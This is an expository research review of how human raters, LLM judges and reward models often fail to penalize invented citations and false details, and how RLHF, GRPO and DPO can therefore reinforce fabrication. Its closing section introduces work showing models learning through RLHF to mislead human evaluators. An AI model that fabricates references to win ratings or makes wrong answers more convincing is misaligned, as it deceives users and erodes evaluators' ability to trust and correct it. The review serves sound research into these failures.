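The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 80.7% of the time, ranging from 67% in physics to 91% in history. The published results give only averages for each field, so they don't show whether the experts were choosing the more factual answer. Both the human answers and GPT-4's scored high on factuality and low on completeness and references, and GPT-4's scored better overall in every field. Experts who cared only about facts or only about fluent prose could have produced this result. A proper test would count how often the answer with more factual errors won. The public dataset contains both the marks and the choices needed to run it.

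GPT-4 won four out of five comparisons even though some of its answers contained incorrect or invented web links and the experts marked down its references. When explaining their choices, the experts often mentioned clarity, conciseness and ease of understanding as well as correctness.

The experts also disagreed a good deal about which answer was better. On questions that more than one of them judged, their agreement averaged 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and in physics it was 0.01. The overall choice is not objective even when an expert reads closely and knows the subject, so a single expert's label is weak evidence about any particular sentence in the answers.

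### Citations as a reason to prefer an answer

Raters might overlook a false detail, but it can also count in the answer's favor. An invented citation makes an answer look better supported, so a rater who trusts it has a reason to prefer that answer.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Search Arena* that references attract votes. Between March and May 2025, they collected more than 12,000 votes on a public website where people put questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. They added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model, in which each feature's coefficient shows how much it raises an answer's score. Answers with more citations scored higher (0.209), as did longer answers (0.334).

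For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each claim with the web page cited for it. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.285, almost the same as the 0.273 for citations to irrelevant pages. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one more unit of supporting citations on the study's normalized scale would give a win rate of 57.1%, and one more unit of irrelevant citations would give 56.8%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

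These are correlations, and models that cite more may also write better answers in ways the analysis did not capture. The irrelevant citations also pointed to real pages, and the coefficients describe differences in the number of citations across many answers, so they don't measure how much one invented reference counts. Still, voters did not reward supporting citations far more than irrelevant ones, as we would expect if they cared whether citations supported the claims.

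Researchers who judge scientific answers seem to be more discriminating about citations. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, the number of citations mattered less than on Search Arena, and voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons, controlling for length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while drawing on a wider spread of sources made an answer 1.8 points more likely to win.

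Not every expert task gives this result. In votes on literature reviews for *OmniScientist* (2025), a project on AI systems for scientific research, answers with more citations consistently did better, and a large difference in citations almost decided the vote. A literature review should cover many papers, so voters had some reason to count them. But even references that the text barely discussed seemed to make a review look more credible.

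Hou and colleagues also found that people penalize citation problems they can see. The researchers counted mismatches, such as a "[7]" in the text with no seventh entry in the reference list, in 169 comparisons judged by doctoral-level annotators. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. This penalty would not apply to answer A, because its invented reference has a matching entry in the list.

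Some experiments change only an answer's references, which comes closer to comparing A with B. Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both people and LLM judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* Following their method, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) added book citations, website references and quotations from famous people to answers to see whether they would sway an LLM judge. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), the work by Chen and colleagues showed that judges overlook misinformation and respond to cues of authority.

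### LLM judges after 2023

The GPT-4 version that Wu and Aji used dates from June 2023, and neither it nor Claude-1 is a guide to how the best judges of late 2026 behave. GPT-5's results on medical answers are more recent, but they measure error detection, not how much an error counts when two answers are compared.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of a false statement better than Wu and Aji had. They took one model's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4, and changed one salient fact in every answer by hand. For example, they might change a claim that something always held to a claim that it never held. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, and its instructions listed correctness as one of five criteria.

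The changed facts reduced the model's score by 13%, so a win rate of 40% would fall to about 35%. Making the answers as concise as possible reduced the score by 63%, even though the instructions were to keep every factual claim. Giving them a sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. These errors were prominent, and a judge might react even less to an invented reference. On the other hand, the judge compared the true and false versions each with a third answer, not with each other, and an error could change the result only when the comparison was close.

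*Faithful or Fabricated?* cites work by Lee and colleagues in which LLM judges penalized expressions of uncertainty but people did not. Such a judge would tend to favor an answer with an invented date over one that expresses uncertainty about the date.

Hou and colleagues tested four more recent open-weight judges: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Skywork-Critic, which its developers had trained specifically to compare answers. None of them penalized mismatched citations as strongly as people had. The researchers then damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text unchanged. They replaced the years with future years or wrong past years, shuffled the words of the titles, or swapped the web addresses between entries.

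Wrong years or shuffled titles in an answer's reference list made all four judges less likely to choose it, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapped web addresses reduced their likelihood of choosing it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two judges. The judges evidently react to the contents of a reference list, even without a search engine.

It is less clear that the judges were reacting to falsehood. Every judge penalized wrong past years more than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, although a paper from the future is obviously impossible and a paper with the wrong past year looks normal. The judges may have recognized some of the papers and remembered their dates, but that would not explain why they penalized impossible dates less. The changes also affected the whole list, so the penalty for one bad entry among several good ones would probably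 be smaller. The swapped addresses are the most worrying case for answer A, because every title and address looked normal and only someone who followed the links would have found the error.

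## What a reward model learns from labels that rarely catch the error

Raters who notice that the reference in answer A is invented mark A down, but others may prefer A because it includes a reference. Training fits a single score gap between the two answers to all of these choices, so the gap can favor A when few raters notice the error.

### The expected penalty

Answers A and B in the insulin example differ only in A's invented reference. Let d be the detection rate. Let b be the reference's appeal, meaning the score advantage it gives A among raters who take it for real. Let c be its cost, meaning the points that A loses with a rater who notices. A rater who misses the invention picks A with probability σ(b), and a rater who notices picks A with probability σ(b − c). Across all raters, A beats B with probability

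P = d·σ(b − c) + (1 − d)·σ(b)

The fitted score gap is then the log-odds of P:

gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose, for illustration, that b = 0.4 and c = 2. Raters who don't notice the fabrication then pick A about 60% of the time, and raters who notice it pick A about 17% of the time.

| Detection rate | A beats B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.9% | +0.40 |
| 12% | 54.7% | +0.19 |
| 20% | 51.3% | +0.05 |
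| 28.56% | 47.6% | −0.10 |
| 50% | 38.3% | −0.48 |
| 100% | 16.8% | −1.60 |

Cecil and Freedman's medical experts caught 12% of errors, and their annotators as a whole caught about 20%. Nahar and colleagues' participants judged 28.56% of subtle fabrications correctly. At that last rate, the penalty is only about 6% of what full detection would produce, because the reference's appeal to raters who don't notice the error cancels most of the effect of those who do. Wu and Aji's crowd workers preferred a correct answer to one with a minor error 52.4% of the time, which also gives a gap of about 0.10, though many other combinations of b, c and d would give the same figure.

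The break-even detection rate is the value of d at which P equals one half:

d* = (σ(b) − ½) / (σ(b) − σ(b − c))

In the example this is 0.0987 / 0.4307, or about 23%. Below it, A wins more comparisons than B and the labels reward the invention. The result depends heavily on the two assumed values:

| | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1 | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| b = 0.4 | 40% | 23% | 17% |
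| b = 0.8 | 79% | 41% | 29% |

Making raters stricter helps only up to a point. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives an example of a strict rule for LLM judges, under which any answer with a hallucinated detail is automatically inferior to one without. Such a rule raises c, but a judge can apply it only to details it recognizes as false. Even if every judge who noticed the fabricated detail rejected A, the break-even rate for b = 0.4 would still be 16%.

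The appeal can also be zero or negative. SciArena's voters were slightly less likely to pick an answer with more citations, and for raters like them an invented reference would lose comparisons however rarely they detected the invention. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses a similar condition in its formal model of hallucination, where the danger arises when a reward model doesn't penalize a fluent falsehood enough, but it also assumes this about reward models rather than measuring it.

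### When the rival has a real reference or is shorter

Answer C has a real reference in the same place. To a rater who looks up neither paper, the two references are equally attractive, so b = 0 and

P = d·σ(−c) + (1 − d)/2

This is below one half whenever d and c are above zero, so the detection rate doesn't have to pass a break-even point. With c = 2, a detection rate of 28.56% gives a gap of −0.44, and even 5% gives −0.08. Pairs like this are a reward model's best chance of learning to prefer real references. The calculation assumes that raters never mistake the real paper for a fake and that the invented one doesn't look better. The second assumption may be too optimistic, since a model that makes up a paper can give it a title that fits the claim exactly.

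A has a further advantage over the shorter answer D because its account is fuller. This advantage, q, is added to b in both terms of the original formula. Wu and Aji's crowd workers preferred a full-length answer to one half as long, which implies a q of roughly 0.7. With that value and a detection rate of 28.56%, A beats D 62% of the time. B, which has the same account without the reference, would beat D 67% of the time. The fabricated reference changes about one label in twenty, and the break-even detection rate rises to 54%. Such pairs mostly teach a reward model that raters like fuller answers.

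### Why noisy labels might be enough

A large set of labels can be informative even if individual raters are unreliable. If raters pick A over B 47.6% of the time, it takes about 1,700 comparisons of this kind to distinguish that rate from an even split, using a threshold of two standard errors. If raters always caught the error, nine would be enough. But preference datasets are large. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on sets of 80,000 and 270,000 pairs. As long as detection is above break-even and the misses are random, enough data makes the penalty distinguishable from noise.

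A reward model starts out as a language model trained on far more text than any rater has read, so it may also contain information about claims its raters didn't check. If raters reject false claims when they know the subject, training could teach the reward model to give lower scores for any claim that seems false given that information, including claims the raters let through.

Malik and colleagues' results fit this idea. They trained reward models of two sizes on the same preference pairs and measured how often each one picked the only accurate answer out of four. For models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, the rate rose from 74.3% at 8 billion parameters to 81.3% at 70 billion. For those built on Tulu 3, another open model family, it rose from 73.3% to 80.8%. The labels were the same, so the improvement must have come from the underlying models, and the larger ones may have stored more facts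 or learned more from the labels.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) has a small example that comes close to comparing A with B. A reward model based on Qwen3-32B scored answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" Adding a false nickname to the correct answer, "also known as The City of Love", lowered the score. A true nickname, "The Eternal City", also lowered it at first, but the score partly recovered by the end of the phrase. So the reward model penalized the extra words but also distinguished the true nickname from the false one. But this is a single question about a famous city, and an invented journal from 1922 is a much harder test.

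### Misses that do not average out

Averaging removes random mistakes, but raters miss some kinds of error much more often than others. Suppose that half of the invented references look odd and raters catch 60% of them, while the other half look ordinary and raters catch 5%. The average detection rate is 32.5%, well above break-even. But a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds will fit each separately, penalizing the odd-looking references with a gap of −0.66 and rewarding the ordinary-looking ones with a gap of +0.31. Collecting more labels only makes these two estimates more precise.

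The appeal of detail causes a further problem because the reward model learns it from every pair that contains a reference, and most references may be real. Suppose the reward model cannot tell real references from invented ones and has to value them all alike. Let f be the share of references in the training answers that are invented, and assume that raters never reject a real one. An answer with a reference then beats the same answer without one with probability

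P = σ(b) − f·d·(σ(b) − σ(b − c))

This is the original formula with f·d in place of d. If one reference in ten is invented, f·d cannot exceed 10%, well under the break-even rate of 23%. Even if raters caught every invention, the reward model would still add 0.22 points for any reference, real or not. Better raters are therefore of limited use unless the reward model can distinguish invented references from real ones.

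A reward model is likely to lack the same knowledge as the policy. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, checked 700 sentences from model answers by hand. They found that 24% of sentences were correct when the subject and object never appeared together in a reference corpus, compared with 81% when they appeared together at least 20 times. Models evidently make most of their mistakes about things that few people have written down. Fan and colleagues note that a judge with similar pretraining may have the same gaps, so it would be least able to help where the policy most often goes wrong.

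Common practice may make the overlap worse. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from the model they were built on, and that reinforcement learning worked much better when the reward model and the policy came from the same family. Choosing both from one family therefore makes training smoother, but it probably also means the reward model shares many of the policy's misconceptions.

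An invented reference could be an exception, because a reward model might learn to give lower scores to answers that cite authors and journals absent from its training data. But it would then also give lower scores to answers that cite obscure real papers.

### One wrong word against a longer answer

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tested whether reward models prefer a correct answer to a false one with a more attractive style. GPT-4o answered 183 factual prompts and inserted errors into copies of its answers, and people confirmed that each original was right and each copy wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote every answer in two plainer styles, which gave three versions of each: a summary of about 40 tokens, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings and lists. The table shows how often three of the reward models scored the correct answer higher.

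| Reward model | Correct answer has the richer style | Same style | False answer has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 72.9% | 82.7% | 80.3% |

The Skywork model had the best overall score on the benchmark, which also covers code, math and safety. It scored the correct answer higher four times out of five when the two answers matched in style, so it could often detect the error. But when the false answer was longer or better formatted, the model scored it higher two times out of three.

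The difference in length was extreme, since the detailed answers averaged 350 to 490 tokens. An 8-token reference would have a much smaller effect. Not every model has this weakness, either. SOLAR, a DPO-trained chat model used here as a reward model, did well even when the false answer had the richer style, though it seems to lean toward short answers.

An example about Schrödinger's cat shows the effect on a smaller scale. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct answer, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised it to 4.66. LLM judges have a similar weakness, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) concludes from a separate example that an LLM judge alone cannot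 ensure factuality.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report in *Patterning in Practice* that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on those pairs exaggerate this preference. Their reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, averaged 42.4% across RM-Bench's four subjects when the wrong answer had the richer style. They then estimated how each training pair affected the benchmark results, gave helpful pairs more weight, and trained again.

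The score rose by 14.2 points on those difficult comparisons, but fell by 14.0 points where the correct answer had the richer style and by 1.5 points where the styles matched. The reweighted model therefore favored style less but was no better at recognizing errors. In the formula, this lowers b and changes nothing else. This still helps, because a lower b also lowers the break-even rate.

### Errors that models make on their own

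The factuality section of RewardBench 2 has 475 questions, most of them from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. A reward model has to give the accurate answer the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, scores ranged from 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an LLM judge, to 87.2% for LMUnit, a specialized judge with 72 billion parameters. Skywork's second-generation 8B model scored 84.6%, compared with 69.9% for the company's earlier model built on the same Llama model. The newer Skywork model therefore scored the accurate answer above an inaccurate one in between 85% and 95% of individual comparisons, depending on how many inaccurate answers beat the accurate one on each question it failed.

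These 2025 results are good, but some of the inaccurate answers came from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. The others came from models that made mistakes without being told to, and reward models did worse on those. One planted error, in an answer about cricket, was a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which a reader could doubt without knowing the rules. Natural errors lack such obvious signs, and they are the kind that appear in training. Tests with planted errors therefore probably make reward models look better than they are.

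The way Malik and colleagues sorted the answers also favors the reward models. They kept a question only when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 agreed on which answer was accurate, and discarded about 30%. An error that both models overlooked could not count against an answer, and the answer marked as accurate might contain one.

Reward models trained on the Tulu preference set scored 9 to 13 points higher on factuality than otherwise similar ones trained on the Skywork set. GPT-4o labeled the Tulu pairs and also helped decide which benchmark answers were accurate, so part of the advantage may be agreement with GPT-4o. The Tulu set was also more than three times as large. Still, whole-answer labels evidently can carry considerable information about accuracy.

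Errors written by a model can themselves be defective. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an experiment in which one LLM judge seemed to be 32 points worse at spotting false answers in Turkish than in English. The gap remained when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. A wrong setting had cut the false Turkish answers down to a few words, which Ballı discovered only by reading them. RM-Bench's human checks guard against this kind of failure, and Malik and colleagues spot-checked their examples.

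More recent evidence on very small errors comes from mathematics. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) has judges choose between a correct and an incorrect proof in a formal language that a computer can check. When the incorrect proof was a minimal variation on the correct one, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46% and GPT-5.2 scored 26%, the worst result for each model among five kinds of error. Stronger models have since appeared, and a proof checker can settle such cases without a judge. As in the factual tests, though, the judges had difficulty catching a small change to a sound answer.

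### False statements in long answers

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, varied the length of the answer and the position of the error. They had Gemini 2.5 write answers to 100 prompts, at eight lengths from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o wrote false statements to fit the surrounding text. They inserted a false statement into one copy of an answer and a similar but true statement at the same place in another copy, then checked which copy a reward model preferred. A parallel test used harmful phrases.

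They made one insertion for every 1,000 tokens, or eight for the longest answers, but each pair probably contained only one false statement. One pair for each insertion would give 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 3,600 pairs per version, or 7,200 in all, which is exactly the number they report.

In a test of two models, GPT-4o, acting as a judge, did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but got worse as answers grew longer, and it caught errors in the middle less often than those at the beginning or end. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a reward model that outputs only a score, performed about equally well at every length but caught errors more often near the end. The researchers suggest that training on preference pairs makes such models focus on later text, because the two sequences in a pair begin with the same prompt and differ only after it.

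These results suggest that the reference in answer A is in a place where an error is easier to catch, at the end of a short answer. A wrong date halfway through a long report would be harder for either model. The test also pairs a false statement with a true one, so it resembles comparing A with C. It doesn't measure the appeal of having a detail at all, which can turn the comparison between A and B in favor of the invented detail.

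Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may not show the same weaknesses. On the main part of the benchmark, which tests general preferences between long answers, that version of GPT-4o scored 60.9%, while two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each scored above 74%.

### Training on swapped labels

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with labels held out from training. Bad training labels barely change the result, as Wenbin Wu (2026) showed in *Aligning to Illusions*, a study of "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice.

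Wu first had 50 people from Prolific each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explain half of their choices. In four cases, the page that asked for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected and presented it as the one they had picked. They objected 9% of the time. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was then shown an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". This shows how easily a reader can approve of a confident false statement, but the 91% of switches that drew no objection is not an error rate for preference labels, because the switch came after the choice.

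Wu then trained small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 of Anthropic's published preference pairs after swapping the winner and loser in some of them. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy on clean test labels fell by only 0.9 points. With 30% swapped, the smaller model was still above 61%. Guessing gets 50%, and the model had not scored much higher with fewer swaps. The average score gap between winners and losers was far more sensitive. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

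The Bradley-Terry formula explains why random label errors can shrink the score gap while barely changing accuracy. Swapping a random share s of the labels changes P to P + s(1 − 2P), which is closer to one half but never past it if s is below 50%. In the insulin example with full detection, 30% random swaps would shrink the gap from −1.6 to −0.54, and A would still lose. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it barely changes. Missed fabrications are worse than random swaps because they all shift P in the same direction. They can move P past one half, which happens in the example once more than 77% of raters miss the fabrication.

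The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of the test pairs. It changed 23% when the swapped pairs had the largest gaps, and 20% when they were chosen at random. Two answers that differ by one reference are nearly always close in quality, so mistakes about fabricated details fall among the labels that change the model's preferences most when they are wrong. Swapped labels also made the reward model depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% random swaps.

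Wu had test labels without the swaps, but a developer's test labels normally come from the same raters as the training labels, and those raters miss the same errors in both sets. If they prefer A to B, a reward model that also prefers A is scored as correct.

The reward model's own scores don't reveal the problem either. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, took the answer each reward model scored highest among 1 to 64 of them, and scored those answers again with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. As the number of candidates grew, every reward model's own scores for its chosen answers kept rising. But when scored by the model trained on unswapped labels, the chosen answers improved less the more labels Wu had swapped, and at 50% they didn't improve at all.

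## How the training update treats the false words, and what happened to error rates

When developers train the policy on a reward model's scores, each score covers a whole answer, so it doesn't separate the 8 invented tokens in answer A from the 292 accurate ones. Training still reduced fabrication in several experiments. In others, fabrication became more common, and the main difference was whether false details lowered the score.

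### One score for 300 tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T|x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

Here T is the number of tokens. An update that pushes up the sum pushes on every term, including those for the invented reference.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, the reward model scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

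advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO then applies this one number to every token in the answer, as Li and colleagues explain. Suppose answer A to the insulin question receives a reward of 0.9, and three other answers receive 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.122, so A's advantage is 0.2 / 0.122, or about +1.63. All 300 of A's tokens receive +1.63, including the 8 that make up the invented reference. The two answers that scored 0.6 receive −0.82 on every token, even if everything in them is true.

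Now suppose the reward model does penalize the invented reference and gives A only 0.8. A still has the best score in the group, and its advantage is still +1.51, so the update makes the invented reference more likely despite the penalty.

Tokens with the same advantage can change by different amounts. The push on a token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, is the advantage times (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. With an advantage of 1.63, the push is 1.63 × 0.02, or 0.03, for the word "of" if the model gave it a probability of 98%, and 1.63 × 0.8, or 1.30, for an invented author's name with a probability of 20%. Models probably give many invented details lower probabilities than the ordinary words around them, so the invented words may change the most.

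InstructGPT used an older algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), which can give tokens different amounts of credit within an answer. PPO trains a second network to predict the final score from the text so far, and a token can earn more credit if the predicted score rises when it appears. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI initialized this network from the reward model, and it was trained to predict the reward model's scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with references, PPO can give an invented reference extra credit.

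### The invented words in a DPO pair

DPO also applies one weight to a whole answer. Differentiating its loss gives

gradient = −β · σ(s(loser) − s(winner)) · [∇ log π(winner) − ∇ log π(loser)]

where s(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the policy's implicit score for an answer, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which pushes the winner's tokens up and the loser's tokens down. The factor β · σ(…) is the same for every token in the pair. With β = 0.1, it is 0.05 at the start of training, when both implicit scores are zero, and 0.04 once the winner leads by 0.4.

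If a rater prefers A to the shorter answer D, DPO trains the model to make all 300 tokens of A more likely, including the invented reference, and to make D's true statements less likely. If the rater prefers D, DPO trains the model to make A's accurate account less likely along with the invented reference.

The comparison between A and B works differently because their first 292 tokens are identical. The terms for those tokens cancel, leaving only the reference and the markers that end each answer. A label therefore acts almost entirely on the invented words, discouraging them if it favors B, as a developer would want, but encouraging them if it favors A. If 476 of 1,000 raters pick A and 524 pick B, the opposing labels mostly cancel, and their net effect at the start of training equals that of 48 labels for B. Most real pairs are more like A and D, because answers that a model writes separately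 rarely share such a long opening.

### Bias and noise

When a model learns to fabricate, spreading one score over every token usually does less harm than using a score that doesn't reflect the fabrication. If the score ignores or rewards false details, training is biased, because the average update does not discourage them and even encourages them if they make answers more attractive. If false details lower the score, the average update does discourage them, although updates are noisy because the score covers the whole answer.

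To see why, suppose that the policy finishes its account of the insulin treatment and then either adds an invented reference, with probability q, or stops. The average push on the reference is

q(1 − q) × (average score with the reference − average score without it)

If the explanation is equally good on average in answers with and without the invented reference, its quality cancels out over many groups. In one group, answer A may win because of its clear explanation, and the invented reference is rewarded along with it. In another group, an equally clear answer without the reference scores higher. The explanation adds the same amount to the average score of both kinds of answer, which leaves only the reference's own effect. GRPO's scaling changes the size of each update, but it shouldn't usually change the overall direction.

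We can roughly estimate how many answers this takes from the earlier insulin calculation, which assumed that an invented reference raises an answer's score by 0.4 points with raters who believe it and lowers it by 2 points with raters who notice. Suppose also that the policy adds the reference to half of its answers, and that the quality of the rest of the answer has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about the advantage of a full account over one half as long. The effect of the reference then reaches two standard errors after about 16 × (0.7 / effect)² answers.

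| Detection rate | Effect of the reference on the score | Answers needed | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | +0.19 | about 220 | toward the invention |
| 28.56% | −0.10 | about 800 | away from it |
| 50% | −0.48 | about 35 | away from it |
| 100% | −1.60 | about 3 | away from it |

With a detection rate of 28.56%, a few dozen answers could easily push the policy toward inventing references by chance, but several thousand would probably correct it. With a detection rate of 12%, more answers make it more certain that the policy learns to invent references. A developer can therefore reduce noise by sampling more answers, but can remove the bias only by changing the labels or the reward.

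Sampling is also slow to break an established habit. If the policy adds the invented reference 99% of the time, q(1 − q) is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at 50%. In almost every group, all the answers then contain an invented reference, so comparing them provides no signal about whether to include one.

Li and colleagues compare the noise in a whole-answer update with the noise in an update confined to the factual tokens. They prove that the confined update has lower variance whenever four times the average squared number of false tokens is less than the length of the answer. Answer A, with eight invented tokens out of 300, barely meets this condition, since 4 × 8² is 256. With nine invented tokens the figure would be 324, and the proof would no longer guarantee lower variance, although the variance might still be lower. The proof also assumes that the gradients of different tokens are not negatively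 correlated on average.

### InstructGPT against two different baselines

OpenAI introduced InstructGPT to the public in January 2022. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the model made up facts less often than GPT-3. This was true, but GPT-3 had received no post-training, so the comparison combines the effects of two steps. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by its contractors, and only then trained it on preferences. The figures that OpenAI published for all three stages separate the two effects:

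| Measure | GPT-3 | After imitation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The percentages are shares of answers, not of claims, and they combine models of several sizes. They come from tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Imitation training cut the rate by about four-fifths, and preference training then more than doubled it. The research paper reports a somewhat higher rate for InstructGPT, 21%, perhaps because its figure covers a different mix of models.

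This does not prove that preference training taught the model to fabricate. The rate counts whole answers, and a longer answer gives the model more chances to make something up. Summarization, extraction and question answering from a supplied text were also less than 9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data, so the labels contained few examples of this kind of error. But if the contractors who marked the hallucinations missed many of them, the true rates were higher at every stage.

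On TruthfulQA, by contrast, preference training doubled the score, although imitation had slightly lowered it. A likely reason is that a false answer to one of TruthfulQA's short questions tends to be false as a whole, whereas a detail added to a summary is a small part of the text and may not determine the label.

Even after preference training, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers rather than confident false ones when the prompt told it to reply "I have no comment" if it was unsure. It did this more reliably than GPT-3.

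### Longer answers with more false claims

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement of how preference training affects individual claims. The researchers trained Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, to imitate human answers to 3,200 instructions. The resulting model then wrote several answers to each of 20,000 further instructions and rated its own answers on how well they followed the instruction. The researchers used the highest- and lowest-rated answers as pairs for DPO.

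They measured accuracy with FActScore, which automatically splits an answer into single claims and checks each one against reference text. The table compares the model before and after DPO. The test sets were biographies of 183 people, 241 factual questions from the general benchmark AlpacaEval, and 141 prompts from FAVA, a collection of requests that require knowledge.

| Test set | False claims per answer | Correct claims per answer | Average share correct | Change in length |
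|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 26.8 → 35.0 | 21.1 → 24.6 | 44.7% → 42.3% | +22% |
| AlpacaEval (factual questions) | 29.0 → 34.6 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 38.6% → 41.6% | +64% |
| FAVA | 25.8 → 26.8 | 21.2 → 28.1 | 54.4% → 52.9% | +69% |

After training, answers contained more false claims on all three test sets, but also more correct ones. The average biography gained 11.7 claims, of which 8.2 were false. On the AlpacaEval questions, the share of claims that were correct rose slightly. On FAVA, that share fell when averaged answer by answer, but rose from about 45% to 51% when all claims were pooled. Longer answers therefore explain much of the increase in errors, and the proportion of false claims clearly rose only in the biographies.

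On the full AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model trained with DPO in 72.9% of comparisons. A developer who looked only at this win rate would have seen a large improvement but not the extra false claims.

The labels came from a language model, so the result is not direct evidence about human raters. Llama-2-Chat, the version of the model that Meta trained with human feedback, did even worse on the biographies, with 43.6 false claims per answer. But Meta used different, proprietary data throughout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the preference labels. Rewards from an LLM judge also increased hallucination in a separate training run, which is covered later alongside scores based on fact checks.

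Lin and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that changed only what the labels measured. They labeled pairs by the share of claims in each answer that a fact-checking system could confirm, then trained the same starting model with DPO. False claims fell from 26.8 to 23.9 per biography, from 29.0 to 19.0 per AlpacaEval answer, and from 25.8 to 15.9 per FAVA answer. The labels still applied to whole answers and did not mark the false words. The model followed instructions less well than the one trained on the original labels, winning 40.8% of comparisons with it.

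Training on both sets of labels avoided that loss. The combined model won 51.7% of comparisons with the model trained only on instruction-following labels, and made fewer false claims on every test set. But in the biographies it made 30.3 false claims per answer, more than the model made before any preference training.

### Correct labels that increased fabrication

Even labels that favor the more accurate answer can make a model fabricate more if that answer contains facts the model doesn't know. Lin and colleagues found this in a pilot study that trained Llama-2 7B on biographies of 500 people. They gave one copy of the model access to a search system, which raised the share of correct claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then ran DPO with that copy's biographies as the preferred answers and the unaided model's as the rejected ones.

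Although the preferred answers were more accurate on average, the trained model's share of correct claims fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, and its false claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. When the model wrote both answers in each pair unaided, and the preferred answer was the one FActScore rated more accurate, the share of correct claims rose from 37.9% to 41.6%.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to unfamiliar information in the preferred answers. DPO's effect on individual tokens could explain how this happens. When a preferred answer includes a person's date of birth that the search system found but the model did not know, DPO raises the probability of that date's tokens. The date is useless for describing anyone else, so the model may carry over the habit of stating a date when it describes other people.

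The same problem could affect the comparison between A and C, even though the label correctly prefers C's real reference to A's invented one. If a person or a stronger model wrote C, and the policy has never learned that the 1922 paper exists, the label may mostly train the policy to end its answers with a reference.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Preference training can also make errors harder to catch, which affects any later round of labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used human evaluators before and after training, on two tasks with known correct answers.

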